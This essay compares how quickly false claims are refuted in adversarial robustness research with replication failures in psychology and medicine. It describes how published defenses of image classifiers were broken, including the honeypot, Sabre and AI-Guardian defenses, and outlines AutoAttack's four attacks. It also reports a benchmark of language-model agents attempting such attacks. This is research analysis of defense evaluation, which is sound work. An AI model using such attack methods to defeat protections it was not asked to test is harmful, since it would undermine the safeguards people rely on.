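The effects were also smaller in the replications. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports a typical correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so this share fell from about 6% to 1%.

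Much of the delay before the project's refutations was time the project itself took. It began in 2019, when a paper from 2018 was at most a year old, so for the newest papers nearly all of the delay was time spent choosing, organising, running and reporting the tests. A paper from 2009 was already ten years old when the project began.

SCORE's sponsor, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had wanted a faster way to assess new studies than repeating them. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, describes the plan as a search for artificial intelligence systems that could give each study something like a credit score. None of the three automated methods did this consistently well, and people did better. The Center for Open Science reports that two groups of human forecasters correctly predicted the outcomes of replications 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures, compared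 with about 50% for a coin toss. Readers can evidently often tell that a finding is shaky years before anyone publishes a test of it, but their suspicions are wrong about a quarter of the time and don't count as refutation by the definition used here.

A failed replication does not always refute the original finding. Van Aert and colleagues combined SCORE's original and replication results using methods that correct for exaggeration in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications, but they still ruled out an effect of exactly zero in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method. Many of the original papers had therefore probably found a real effect but greatly overstated it. Overstated findings still belong in the comparison because a defense can fail in the same way, as thermometer encoding did, although it is harder to say when such findings have been refuted.

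### Treatments that did not work

In medicine, a false finding can become routine treatment before anyone tests it properly. *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research*, an opinion article by three biomedical researchers, argues that errors in the medical literature can last for years or decades, and that researchers usually correct them by chance rather than through organised effort. Three reviews give some idea of how many errors there are.

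In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), John Ioannidis examined 49 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003, each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. Larger or better-designed studies later contradicted seven of those claims, found weaker effects for another seven and confirmed 20. The remaining 11 were largely untested. Later studies therefore contradicted about a fifth of the 34 tested claims, and contradicted or weakened 41%.

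Claims from randomized trials held up better than claims from other studies. A randomized trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Later research contradicted the claim or found a smaller effect for nine of the 39 claims based on randomized trials and five of the six based on other studies. Two of those five studies, published in May 1993, followed large groups of nurses and male health professionals and found about a third less heart disease among those who took in the most vitamin E. Large trials found no benefit in 1999 and 2000. One of them, the HOPE trial, started recruiting within months of the 1993 papers, but it followed more than 9,500 patients for four and a half years, and its results came more than six years after those papers.

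The other two reviews count medical reversals. For *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice that doctors were already using. Of those 363 studies, 146 (40%) found against the practice, 138 supported it and 79 were inconclusive.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues searched just over 3,000 randomized trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, or about 13% (*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, 2019). This rate isn't directly comparable with the 40% from Prasad's team because the denominators differ. The 3,000 trials include many of new treatments, which can't be reversals, and Prasad's team would get 7% if it divided by all 2,044 articles. Neither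 the 13% nor the 40% is the share of all medical practice that is wrong, since researchers are more likely to run a trial of an established treatment when they have doubts about it.

Both teams counted reversals without measuring how long each practice had lasted. Individual cases suggest that a practice can last a very long time before it is reversed. In vertebroplasty, one of the practices on Prasad's list, doctors inject cement into a fractured vertebra to relieve pain. French doctors first described the technique in 1987, for a different spinal condition, and by the 1990s others were using it on fractures caused by osteoporosis. In August 2009 two trials found that patients improved about equally whether they had vertebroplasty or a sham operation without cement.

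### Hormone therapy

The longest well-documented delay on Ioannidis's list concerns the hormones that many women took after menopause, either oestrogen alone or oestrogen with progestin. Doctors had prescribed them for decades to treat hot flushes. *A Prospective Study of Postmenopausal Estrogen Therapy and Coronary Heart Disease*, published by Stampfer, Willett and colleagues in October 1985, used a long-running survey of American nurses. It reported that women taking oestrogen had less than half as much heart disease as those who had never taken it. A follow-up in 1991, covering more than 48,000 women, found a reduction of 44%.

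Evidence against the claim appeared in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* as the nurses' study. It came from Framingham, a Massachusetts town whose residents researchers had followed since 1948, where women on oestrogen had more cardiovascular disease. Neither study could settle the question, because women who chose to take hormones were on average richer and healthier than those who did not, and saw their doctors more often. Enrolling more nurses would not have removed those differences. By 1992 the American College of Physicians was advising doctors to consider hormones for preventing heart disease.

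In August 1998, thirteen years after the first nurses' paper, a randomized trial called HERS reported on 2,763 women who already had heart disease. After about four years, those on hormones had suffered as many heart attacks and coronary deaths as those on a placebo, and in the first year they had suffered more. Many doctors could still believe that hormones protected healthy women, whom HERS had not tested.

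The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone therapy by giving 16,608 mostly healthy women either a combination of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo, starting in 1993. The organisers planned to follow the women for eight and a half years, but they stopped this part of the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the risks had come to outweigh the benefits. They published the results in July 2002. Heart disease was 29% more common among the women on hormones and breast cancer 26% more common, while hip fractures were a third less common. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were seven additional cases of heart disease.

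Doctors and patients reacted to the trial's results within months. *National Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford, 2004) found that annual prescriptions in the United States had climbed to 90 million by 1999 and stayed near that level until the results came out. By the first half of 2003, prescriptions for the combination tested in the trial were 66% lower than a year earlier, whereas no comparable drop had followed HERS.

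Most participants in the 2002 trial were years past menopause, and later analyses suggest that the risks are lower for women who start treatment earlier. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from these drugs. Later evidence has not restored the broad 1985 claim that hormones prevent heart disease, but the fear of hormones that replaced it seems to have been too general.

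### Cancer research in the laboratory

Corrections are also delayed in laboratory medicine, even though its experiments use cells and mice and don't have to wait for patients to fall ill. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology selected 53 prominent papers from 2010 to 2012 and planned to repeat 193 of their experiments. Its first replication reports appeared in January 2017 and its final results in December 2021. By then the team had repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers. The typical effect was 85% smaller than the original, and 46% of the effects passed more of the project's tests of success than they failed.

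These failures came five to eleven years after the original papers, but as in the psychology projects, the organisers had set the starting dates by choosing which papers to test. The project never obtained a result for about three quarters of the experiments it had set out to repeat. This matters more for the comparison, because any false claims among them were still standing when the project ended.

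### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study by Mehra, Desai and colleagues of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients. The study reported that, among 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals around the world, those who received the drug were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder co-wrote the study. Three days after publication, the World Health Organization suspended its trial of hydroxychloroquine.

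Readers quickly noticed that the paper reported more deaths in Australian hospitals than Australia had recorded nationally by that date. On 28 May, six days after publication, well over a hundred researchers and doctors signed an open letter that listed such problems and asked for the data. The journal asked for an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, saying this would breach its agreements with hospitals, and the other three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication. A less alarming paper based on the same company's data had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May, and its authors also retracted it on 4 June.

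This refutation resembles the break of Sabre more than the hormone trials. In both cases a reader saw a number that could not be right and went back to the original evidence, so nobody had to treat new patients. Showing that the data were unreliable did not settle whether hydroxychloroquine helps or harms. That took a British randomized trial called RECOVERY, which recruited more than 4,600 patients for the comparison in about ten weeks and reported on 5 June that the drug did not reduce deaths.

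Few findings get that much attention. Many experts had reason to read the paper closely in the same week, because it concerned a drug that millions of people might take during a pandemic and had caused a trial to be suspended. RECOVERY also had a very large number of patients to recruit from, and its main outcome was whether they were alive after 28 days.

### Where the years went

These are well-known cases and not a random sample, so a median would mean little. "First refutation" is the earliest prominent one, and a less-known one may have come before it.

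| Claim | First published | First refutation | Interval | Large test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age words slow walking | 1996 | September 2011 | 15 years | None of this experiment |
| Self-control runs out (ego depletion) | 1998 | 2014 | 16 years | 2016 |
| Bem's precognition | 2011 (manuscript 2010) | 2012 (working paper 2010) | About a year or less | None needed |
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease | May 1993 | 1999 | 6 years | 1999 and 2000 |
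| Hormones prevent heart disease | October 1985 | August 1998 | 13 years | July 2002 |
| Surgisphere's hydroxychloroquine data | 22 May 2020 | 28 May 2020 | 6 days | Not applicable |

Each long interval includes both the time before anyone began a test and the time the test took. For vitamin E, the test took up almost all of the interval. For hormones, the Women's Health Initiative recruited its first participants eight years after the nurses' paper and reported its result nine years after that.

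Running the experiments accounts for very little of the delay in correcting the psychology findings. A student can finish an ego depletion experiment in about an hour, and a single laboratory can test enough students for a small study within a term. Psychologists took sixteen years to publish a prominent failed replication because few of them tried to repeat the experiment exactly, and those who did had little chance of publishing the result. The time needed to run a study therefore accounts for much less of the delay in psychology than in medicine. This makes psychology the fairer comparison with robustness research, where a defense can also be tested soon after it appears.

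Research on people also needs permission, whereas an attacker can break a defense on a downloaded copy of the model without putting anyone at risk or needing anyone's consent. A psychologist normally has to get a new experiment approved by an ethics committee, and a project at 23 laboratories may need approval from a committee at each. This takes weeks or months, which is long compared with the two months that AI-Guardian survived but very short compared with sixteen years. The ethical difficulty can be much greater in medicine, because once doctors believe that a treatment saves lives, many of them will consider it wrong to give half of their patients a placebo. A false claim therefore becomes harder to test as more doctors accept it.

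Starting dates are also less certain in medicine than in adversarial robustness, where a defense begins with a paper that states a number and a threat model. Vertebroplasty spread from one condition to another over several years, and doctors were giving women hormones long before anyone claimed in a major journal that they prevented heart disease. Counting from the first patient instead of the first prominent paper would add decades to some of these intervals.

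## How much of the speed comes from cheap reproduction and public attack code?

Researchers can refute a false robustness claim within weeks because breaking a defense takes only its code, a standard set of images, a graphics card and an afternoon of an expert's time. Some false claims still stand for more than a year because nobody takes the time to test them.

### Two and a half hours

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, released a two-and-a-half-hour recording of every keystroke of the attack, from his first look at the code to the final result. He says the attacks on the thirteen defenses he had worked on with Tramèr's team took about as long.

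Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues designed the honeypot defense to lure attackers toward a planted weakness. While training a network, they planted a pattern that reliably made it give a wrong answer. An attack that follows the gradient tends to find this weakness first, and the resulting image causes much the same internal activity in the network as the pattern does. The defense rejects any image whose activity is too similar to the pattern's. They reported a detection score of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one.

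Carlini first searched for changes that fooled the classifier while keeping the network's activity unlike the pattern's, with a weight to balance the two aims. That lowered the score to 0.46. He then pursued one aim at a time. If an image already fooled the classifier, he changed it only to make it look less suspicious to the detector. If it didn't, he changed it to move the classifier towards a wrong answer, leaving out any part of the change that would have made detection easier. The score fell to 0.02, which means adversarial images nearly always looked less suspicious to the detector than ordinary ones.

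Shan's team gave Carlini early access to the code and responded to his attack by adding randomness and more layers to the defense. He did not test the revised version, so his result applies only to the original.

Breaking the defense took a few hours, but Carlini's attack appeared in September 2020, seventeen months after Shan's team posted the first version of their paper in April 2019. Adding this case to the six intervals calculated earlier would raise their median from five and a half months to eight.

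Computing time costs little for image classifiers, though more for large language models. Croce and colleagues timed a standard set of attacks on four defended networks, using a single graphics card, and the runs took 1.6 to 15.1 hours. Such a card rents for a few dollars an hour, so the longest run would cost well under $100.

### The price of a replication

Replicating laboratory work on cancer costs far more. *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research* reports that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology had been running for almost five years by 2019, and that its organisers had cut their plan from 50 studies to 18. They did so mainly because of cost, but also because some original papers left out details of their methods. When the project ended in 2021, press reports put the average cost at about $53,000 per experiment, roughly twice what the organisers had planned.

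Multi-laboratory psychology projects need time more than anything else. Participants in the 2016 ego depletion test spent about 2,000 hours in the laboratory in total, not counting the work of the researchers at 23 sites. SCORE, which replicated findings from 164 papers, took seven years, according to WSJ Free Expression's *Social Science Has a Replication Problem*. Almost 100 institutions took part in those replications, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Studie zu Studien*.

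These projects are a poor guide to how long a first refutation takes, though. A single team could repeat the slow-walking experiment in a few weeks, which is much longer than the afternoon Carlini spent but very short compared with the fifteen years the finding went unchallenged.

### Four attacks in a fixed order

Anyone attacking a defense can start from public code. Libraries such as Foolbox and CleverHans contain ready-made versions of the popular attacks, but the user still has to choose the settings and can easily choose badly.

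Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed most of that choice. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in the same order with the same settings on every model:

1. The first attack repeatedly moves the image along the gradient and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
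2. The second does the same but measures its progress differently.
3. The third uses the gradient to look for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.
4. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help. It looks only at the network's output, so masked gradients don't stop it.

Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. An image counts against the defense if any of the four succeeds.

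The second attack counters defensive distillation's method of protection, which inflated the network's scores until the usual gradient vanished. Croce and Hein divide the gap between the correct class's score and its nearest rival's by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 8 and 4, with the correct class first, the ratio is 2 divided by 6, or one third. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives 200 divided by 600, which is still one third, so inflating them no longer protects the network. On one network, accuracy was 81.3% on unaltered images, 79.7% under the first attack and 41.2% under the second.

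Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models that always give the same answer to the same image, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. In the worst case, robust accuracy fell from a claimed 64% to zero. They also ran nine tests on defenses that use randomness, and robust accuracy fell in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

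The typical drop among the 49 models was only about four points, judging from the individual results. Nearly all the claims were at least slightly exaggerated, and about a quarter were badly wrong. This is far better than the seven failures out of nine at ICLR 2018 or the thirteen out of thirteen in 2020. One reason is that many of the 49 models used some form of adversarial training, which generally works. Another is that an attacker who studied each defense separately could push some of the scores lower.

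AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that masks gradients on purpose, from a claimed 52.4% to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran its random search 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. They added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever the random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

AutoAttack also made it practical to test every defense submitted to a public leaderboard. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims and relied on volunteers to attack them, but they did so too rarely to keep it up to date. The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on each submitted model. By 2021 its leaderboard had more than 120 entries, and storing the models cost $2 a month. In 2026, *VanillaBench*, a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, still calls RobustBench the most widely used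 benchmark of its kind.

RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because no standard test works reliably on them. ME-Net is excluded because it uses randomness. Someone still has to attack these defenses by hand, and they include many of those that had looked strong only because they defeated standard attacks.

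### Donoho's thesis

Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that research in a field speeds up sharply once three practices become nearly effortless: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing on public challenges with a fixed task, an agreed score and a leaderboard. He calls the result frictionless reproducibility. In such a field, a researcher can rerun or modify another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho thinks machine learning has gone furthest in this direction, and that fields with only two of the three practices progress noticeably more slowly.

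Shared datasets and public code clearly helped attackers. Nearly everyone tests defenses on the same few public image datasets, and when a defense's code was available, Carlini could read and break it in an afternoon. The RobustBench leaderboard seems to matter less for refutation, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the ICLR defenses more than two years before it appeared. RobustBench and AutoAttack added routine testing of defenses that no attacker had singled out.

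Donoho also assumes that everyone can compute the score, but this isn't true of robust accuracy. Rerunning a defense's own evaluation normally gives the same inflated number, since the weak attack is part of the code. Someone who repeated the honeypot team's tests would presumably have confirmed the 0.97. Sharing code makes a better attack easy to try, but a researcher still has to think of one. A leaderboard that relied on a single weak attack could even spread false claims faster, by ranking defenses that only mask gradients above defenses that work.

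He is writing about progress in general and supports the thesis mainly with examples. The thesis is about half right as an explanation of fast correction in robustness research. Shared code and data explain why an attack takes little time once someone starts it, but not why months pass before anyone starts.

### Code that stops working

Some obstacles to reproduction remain. Sabre came with incomplete code, which delayed a settled verdict on the defense, and even complete code can stop running within a few years of publication.

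Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, tried to rerun VeriGauge, a toolkit for checking defenses that come with mathematical guarantees. It depended on old versions of Python and of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, and could not use their modern graphics card. They found an older computer with the same type of card the toolkit's developers had used. One set of tests then ran out of memory, and after they fixed that, it tried to allocate 18.5 gigabytes on a card that had 8. They eventually got 16 of the tests to run, more or less.

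Moulton and colleagues compared five of the resulting accuracy figures with the published ones. Two were practically identical, and the largest gap was 7.87 percentage points, between 35.87% and 28%. They treat the larger gaps as a sign of poor reproducibility, but their difficulty in running the toolkit at all is stronger evidence of it. All five of their figures are whole percentages, which suggests that each was measured on about 100 images. With so few images, chance alone would produce a gap of nearly eight points about one time in ten.

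A defense therefore takes the least work to attack soon after publication. If nobody tries in the first few years, a later attacker may have to rebuild the software before starting, and will probably choose a newer target.

The attack also took expertise that the recording doesn't show, since Carlini had been breaking defenses for about four years by then. Shan's team had tried the formula he used in his first attack and failed with it, and he could not explain why his version worked. Experts also have little to gain from breaking one more defense, so few will spend even an afternoon on an obscure paper. Carlini remarks that when ordinary gradient descent is enough to break a defense, researchers learn little beyond the fact that one idea doesn't work.

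### Checking psychology's calculations

Psychologists, too, can check part of a paper on a computer if its authors share their data. In a SCORE study of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics and related fields, only 24% had available data, according to the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*.

The situation is better at *Psychological Science*, a leading journal that has encouraged data sharing for years. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe how the Institute for Replication, which organises such checks, had 67 teams rerun the analyses in 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. The results depended heavily on which data the teams started from:

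| Outcome | From the final dataset | From the raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reproducible | 58.2% | 28.4% |
| Partly reproducible | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Not reproducible | 9.0% | 37.3% |

Researchers produce the final dataset by cleaning the data, excluding some participants and constructing their variables. Those steps were harder to repeat than the final calculation, partly because the raw data were fully available for only 46.3% of the articles.

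The teams found at least one coding or reporting problem in about 63% of the articles. Most were minor, but 40.5% of the flagged articles, or about a quarter of the whole sample, had a problem that could affect the results or their interpretation. Of the packages with clear instructions, 87.5% were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half of the others. Brodeur and colleagues caution that this may be because careful researchers write both better instructions and better code.

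Even if every psychology result could be reproduced from its published data, checking whether it was a fluke would still cost more than checking a robustness claim. A robustness claim is about a model, so an attacker who downloads the defended model can test the claim directly on as many new images as they like. A psychology dataset only records how certain people behaved once, so testing the claim again requires new participants.

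### Can AI agents do the work?

If AI agents could break defenses without an expert's help, the shortage of attackers would matter much less. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025), an early test of this, gave language models the code of 51 defenses from real research and 24 from a course for beginners. The course code had been rewritten to be easy to follow. The agents had to run the defense, obtain a usable gradient, try a single attack step and then extend it to many steps. They succeeded if the attack cut the defense's accuracy to less than half of its level on unaltered images.

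Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only six or nine of the 51 real defenses (the paper gives both figures). Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke the most real defenses, 11 of the 51, but only 13 of the exercises. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, so cost was not the obstacle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the real defenses to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22, so it failed on more than half before it had a gradient to follow. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

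Those models are far behind the current ones, and newer agents can do some of the work that the older models failed at. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which two agents moved about 10,000 lines of an immunology program from TensorFlow to a more modern library. OpenAI sells such agents, so it has an interest in the result. According to the report, agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct.

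This weakness should matter less for breaking defenses than for most research, because a program can count how many altered images fool the model and check that the alterations stay within the limit. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents make progress on tasks with easily verified results, but that two agents asked to answer open research questions produced papers that the experts rejected. Breaking a defense is much closer to the first kind of task. The 2025 scores on this benchmark are probably out of date, but only a new measurement would show whether agents now do better.

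Economists have begun using AI to check papers in bulk. *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an *Economist* article in the *Hindustan Times*, describes a test on 100 papers that five top economics journals accepted in 2026. Refine, a company that sells such checks, ran several AI models on the papers and had a person review the serious errors. The test raised 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error. The journals' referees had missed those errors, so this looks like a useful check, and a fairly cheap one even with human review.

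Pielke, in *The Coming Replication Revolution*, goes further and says that the cost of independently checking published research "has collapsed". One of his examples shows why easier checking may not settle much. An anonymous auditor used AI on 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and listed 147 serious problems, but conceded that none overturned a paper's core result. The auditor published the findings without the underlying code or data, and Zucman dismissed the audit as an "AI hit job". Even if the list took little work to produce, economists still have to check the 147 objections to find out which are right.

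## Why does a working attack settle a dispute that a failed replication leaves open?

The claim made for a defense is that inputs designed to fool the model succeed no more often than a stated rate, so an attack that exceeds that rate disproves it. Anyone with a copy of the defended model can check the attack by running it. Most claims in psychology and medicine are about averages, and one experiment that finds no effect only makes them less likely to be true.

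### What a defense rules out

Suppose a defense is reported to have 90% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images when each pixel may change by up to 0.03. This means that for at least 900 of the images, no permitted change will make the model answer wrongly. If an attacker alters 300 of the images within the limit and the model gets all 300 wrong, its robust accuracy is at most 70%. A sceptic can check this by comparing the altered images with the originals to confirm that every pixel is within the limit, then running them through the model. The sceptic doesn't have to trust the attacker or know how the attacker found the images. If the 90% is supposed to hold for new images too, chance could shift a result from 1,000 images by about two points in either direction, which is too little to explain the 20-point gap.

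*Psychology, replication & beyond* quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is falsified only by a reproducible effect that refutes it, not by a few stray observations. The article calls a failed replication "a further question". A saved set of adversarial images provides a reproducible effect, because the model will misclassify the same images when someone else runs it. If the defense uses randomness, the model will still misclassify most of them.

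### The grey square

Some robustness claims are so strong that we can refute them without running an attack. In a digit image, each pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5 can set them all to 0.5, which turns every image in the test set into the same grey square. A classifier can't tell which digit the square used to be, so with ten equally common digits, any defense will be right only about 10% of the time, whether it always gives the same answer or guesses at random.

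Sabre's paper nevertheless reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at this limit, according to Carlini's blog post. Carlini's attack paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), gives about 92.66%, which GPT-4 read from one of Sabre's graphs, but doesn't name the dataset. Both figures are impossible. The AI-Guardian paper reported that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, although a change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other.

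Sabre's paper also reported 83.57% accuracy on ordinary speech recordings and 95.68% on attacked recordings. Its authors replied that their filter removes more noise when there is more to remove. That might explain why those attacks helped the model. But an attacker can always leave a recording unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack can't be higher than accuracy without an attack.

On the grey square, they conceded that the argument was "theoretically sound" but said this did not guarantee that any attack would find such images. This reply weakens the claim from a defense that no permitted change can fool to one that the attacks in the paper did not fool. It is also odd, because an attacker who has read the argument can submit the grey square.

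The impossible death count in the Surgisphere paper is an example from medicine.

### A replication with 20 people per group

Ego depletion, by contrast, is a claim about an average, so any number of stubborn individuals are compatible with it.

Suppose the true effect is d = 0.5, half a standard deviation, and a psychologist compares two groups of 20 people. The measured difference will vary around 0.5 from one experiment to the next, with a standard error of √(2/20), or about 0.32. With groups of this size, the difference is statistically significant only above roughly 0.63, the threshold worked out earlier for ego depletion. That is 0.13, or about 0.42 standard errors, above the true effect, and a normally distributed result lands at least that far above its average about 34% of the time. The experiment's power is therefore about one third, so a replication of the same size will fail about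 two times in three even though the effect is real.

The replication would fail to find an effect in the original direction 97.5% of the time if there were no effect, and 66% of the time if the effect were real. A failure is therefore only about one and a half times as likely when the effect is absent. Someone who had given the effect a 50% chance of being real should lower that to about 40%.

A larger replication provides stronger evidence, but it can refute the published size of an effect much more easily than the effect's existence. If a real effect would have to be at least 0.5 standard deviations, about 105 people per group would raise the power to 95%, and a failure would lower the same person's confidence that the effect is real from 50% to about 5%. If the true effect is only 0.2, that experiment will still fail about 70% of the time, and the psychologist would need about 650 people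 per group to reach 95% power.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that "inconclusive replications are not failed replications" and that to count as a failure, a replication's data must support the absence of a detectable effect. One test it recommends, called small telescopes, checks whether the replication rules out every effect that the original study had at least a one-in-three chance of detecting. For an original study with groups of 20, that means ruling out effects of 0.5 standard deviations or more. If there were no effect, a replication with 50 people per group would rule these out about 80% of the time. Even then, a small effect might exist, but the original study was too small to have been good evidence for it.

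Trials of medicines have the same problem. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (Held, Pawel and Micheloud, 2024) compares the usual test of a replication, which requires a second significant result in the same direction, with the "two-trials rule" in drug development, which requires each of two trials to be convincing on its own. If a drug works and each trial has 80% power, both will succeed only 64% of the time.

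### Thirteen ways to score a replication

Researchers can disagree about how many findings replicated even after they have the results. SCORE's organisers applied thirteen methods, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, argues that the only coherent approach is to apply the original study's test and criterion and, if the size of the effect was part of the claim, to compare the sizes as well. He thinks the other eleven methods answer different questions. His rule would at least stop people from picking whichever score suits them, but a replication can fail by this rule even when the effect is real, as in the example above.

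Van Aert and colleagues calculated how often seven of these methods would reach the right answer with samples like SCORE's. Most of the replications were nearly certain to detect an effect of the size originally reported, but the methods did poorly when the true effect was small or absent. The researchers recommend only one of the seven, for use when both studies have more than about 2,000 participants.

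When a failed replication doesn't settle a dispute, the reason is usually the original study. It tends to be small, which makes its estimate uncertain, and it was published because its result was significant, which makes the estimate too high. One of the seven methods tests whether the original and replication estimates differ by more than chance would allow. With 97 people in the original study and 10,000 in the replication, this test could still miss a real difference nearly 40% of the time. Adding another 10,000 people to the replication would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the original 97.

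Van Aert and colleagues then estimated whether the true effect was most likely zero, small, medium or large in 211 SCORE pairs, each made up of an original study and its replication. They called a pair inconclusive if none of the four options reached a probability of 75%. This applied to 22.7% of all pairs and 36.6% of those in psychology, but only 5% in sociology, where the original samples were much larger. An effect of zero reached the 75% threshold in 21.3% of the pairs. About 41% of the replications had failed to reach significance, roughly twice the share of pairs with good evidence of no effect.

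Most pairs of original and replication studies did yield an answer, and a replication can settle a good deal if the samples are large enough. When they aren't, van Aert and colleagues suggest running several replications or disregarding a small original study.

### How original authors answer a failed replication

The Open Science Collaboration concluded that its project had not established whether any of its 100 effects was true or false. That leaves the original authors a lot of room to object, usually by arguing that the replication was flawed or differed from the original study in a way that mattered.

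One of the 100 findings was that women with a partner are more attracted to single men than to attached men in the middle two weeks of their cycle, when they are more fertile. Two replications, one in a laboratory and one online, did not find this effect. Bressan (2019), who co-wrote the original study, reanalysed the data from both replications in *Confounds in "Failed" Replications*.

The women had looked at an album of 12 men's faces, each labelled single or attached, and rated how attractive each man was. There were four albums, with the labels on different men, and in two of them the "single" men happened to be better looking. In the replications, 92 fertile women without a partner saw one of those two albums, but only 43 with a partner did. The other two albums went to almost equal numbers, 62 and 61. The better-looking single men were therefore shown mainly to women without a partner,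 for whom the original study had found no effect. Once Bressan allowed for the album, fertility did raise partnered women's preference for single men, and chance alone would produce an effect that large in only about two of every thousand such experiments.

But the original study had also found a stronger effect in women with a partner than in women without one. In the replication data, that difference was still not significant after the correction (p = 0.170, against 0.007 originally). Bressan recovered it only by also taking into account how self-confident the women felt with men, a step she labels exploratory. A reviewer, Ruben Arslan, objected that the replication agreed with the original only after two decisions that sounded plausible in hindsight, and that this was how psychology got into its crisis. Bressan answered that the first correction was enough to restore the main finding,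 and that she was looking for flaws only because the replicators hadn't.

The imbalance is real and anyone can count it, so the replicators should have allowed for it. But Bressan went looking for a flaw after an unwelcome result, and someone who searches a messy dataset for long enough will usually find one. Her reanalysis weakens the replication's evidence against the finding but isn't strong evidence for it. To settle the question, somebody would have to recruit several hundred more women and hand out the albums evenly.

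Bressan describes four more disputed failures, and in those the data can't be corrected at all. In one, writing an essay was supposed to raise participants' self-confidence. The original participants wrote a median of 112 words in the laboratory, while the replication's participants wrote 29 online. The essay may well have done nothing for people who rushed through it. Bressan admits that these results can't show whether a longer essay would have brought the effect back.

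Hidden differences between studies are a weaker explanation for failed replications in general. *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes a project called Many Labs, in which 36 research groups in 12 countries each repeated the same 13 studies. If small local differences often decided whether an effect appeared, the groups should have got conflicting results. But the results for most effects varied little or only moderately between groups, and the two priming effects that failed to replicate failed nearly everywhere. All the groups used the same materials, though, so the project didn't test how much it matters if participants write a quarter of an essay.

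Bressan also argues that a failed replication is no more reliable than the original unless it has more power or a better design. With 20 people per group, neither provides much evidence. But journals mostly publish original studies with positive results, whereas the Open Science Collaboration reported its replications whatever the results, so its replications are less biased than original studies of the same size. Psychologists were still arguing about this in 2025, when an article by Harmon-Jones and colleagues blamed "messy methods" for many failures in research on motivation and emotion, according to Replication Index, a blog critical of psychologists' statistics.

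### How defense authors answer a break

Defense authors also dispute reported breaks, but often over something a program can measure. When Fort found that the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* had exceeded the limit on pixel changes, the attackers only had to fix their code and run it again. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that the largest changes were 20 times the limit and that the defense keeps some robustness when attackers respect it. The corrected attack also left the defense with some robustness.

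Fort also reports that valid attacks on such defenses often change an image in ways that match human perception, and suggests that the field should reconsider how it measures robustness. Running a program can't settle that objection, because it is about what should count as a mistake. The original claim still fails, because it used the standard measure.

A break refutes only the version that the attacker ran. After the three breaks of Sabre described earlier, its authors released a fourth version in June 2024. Carlini broke it by adding a minus sign so that the attack stepped in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 4%. He sent the authors the altered images, which take minutes to check, but by his account they were unwilling to check them, so the attack didn't settle the dispute for them.

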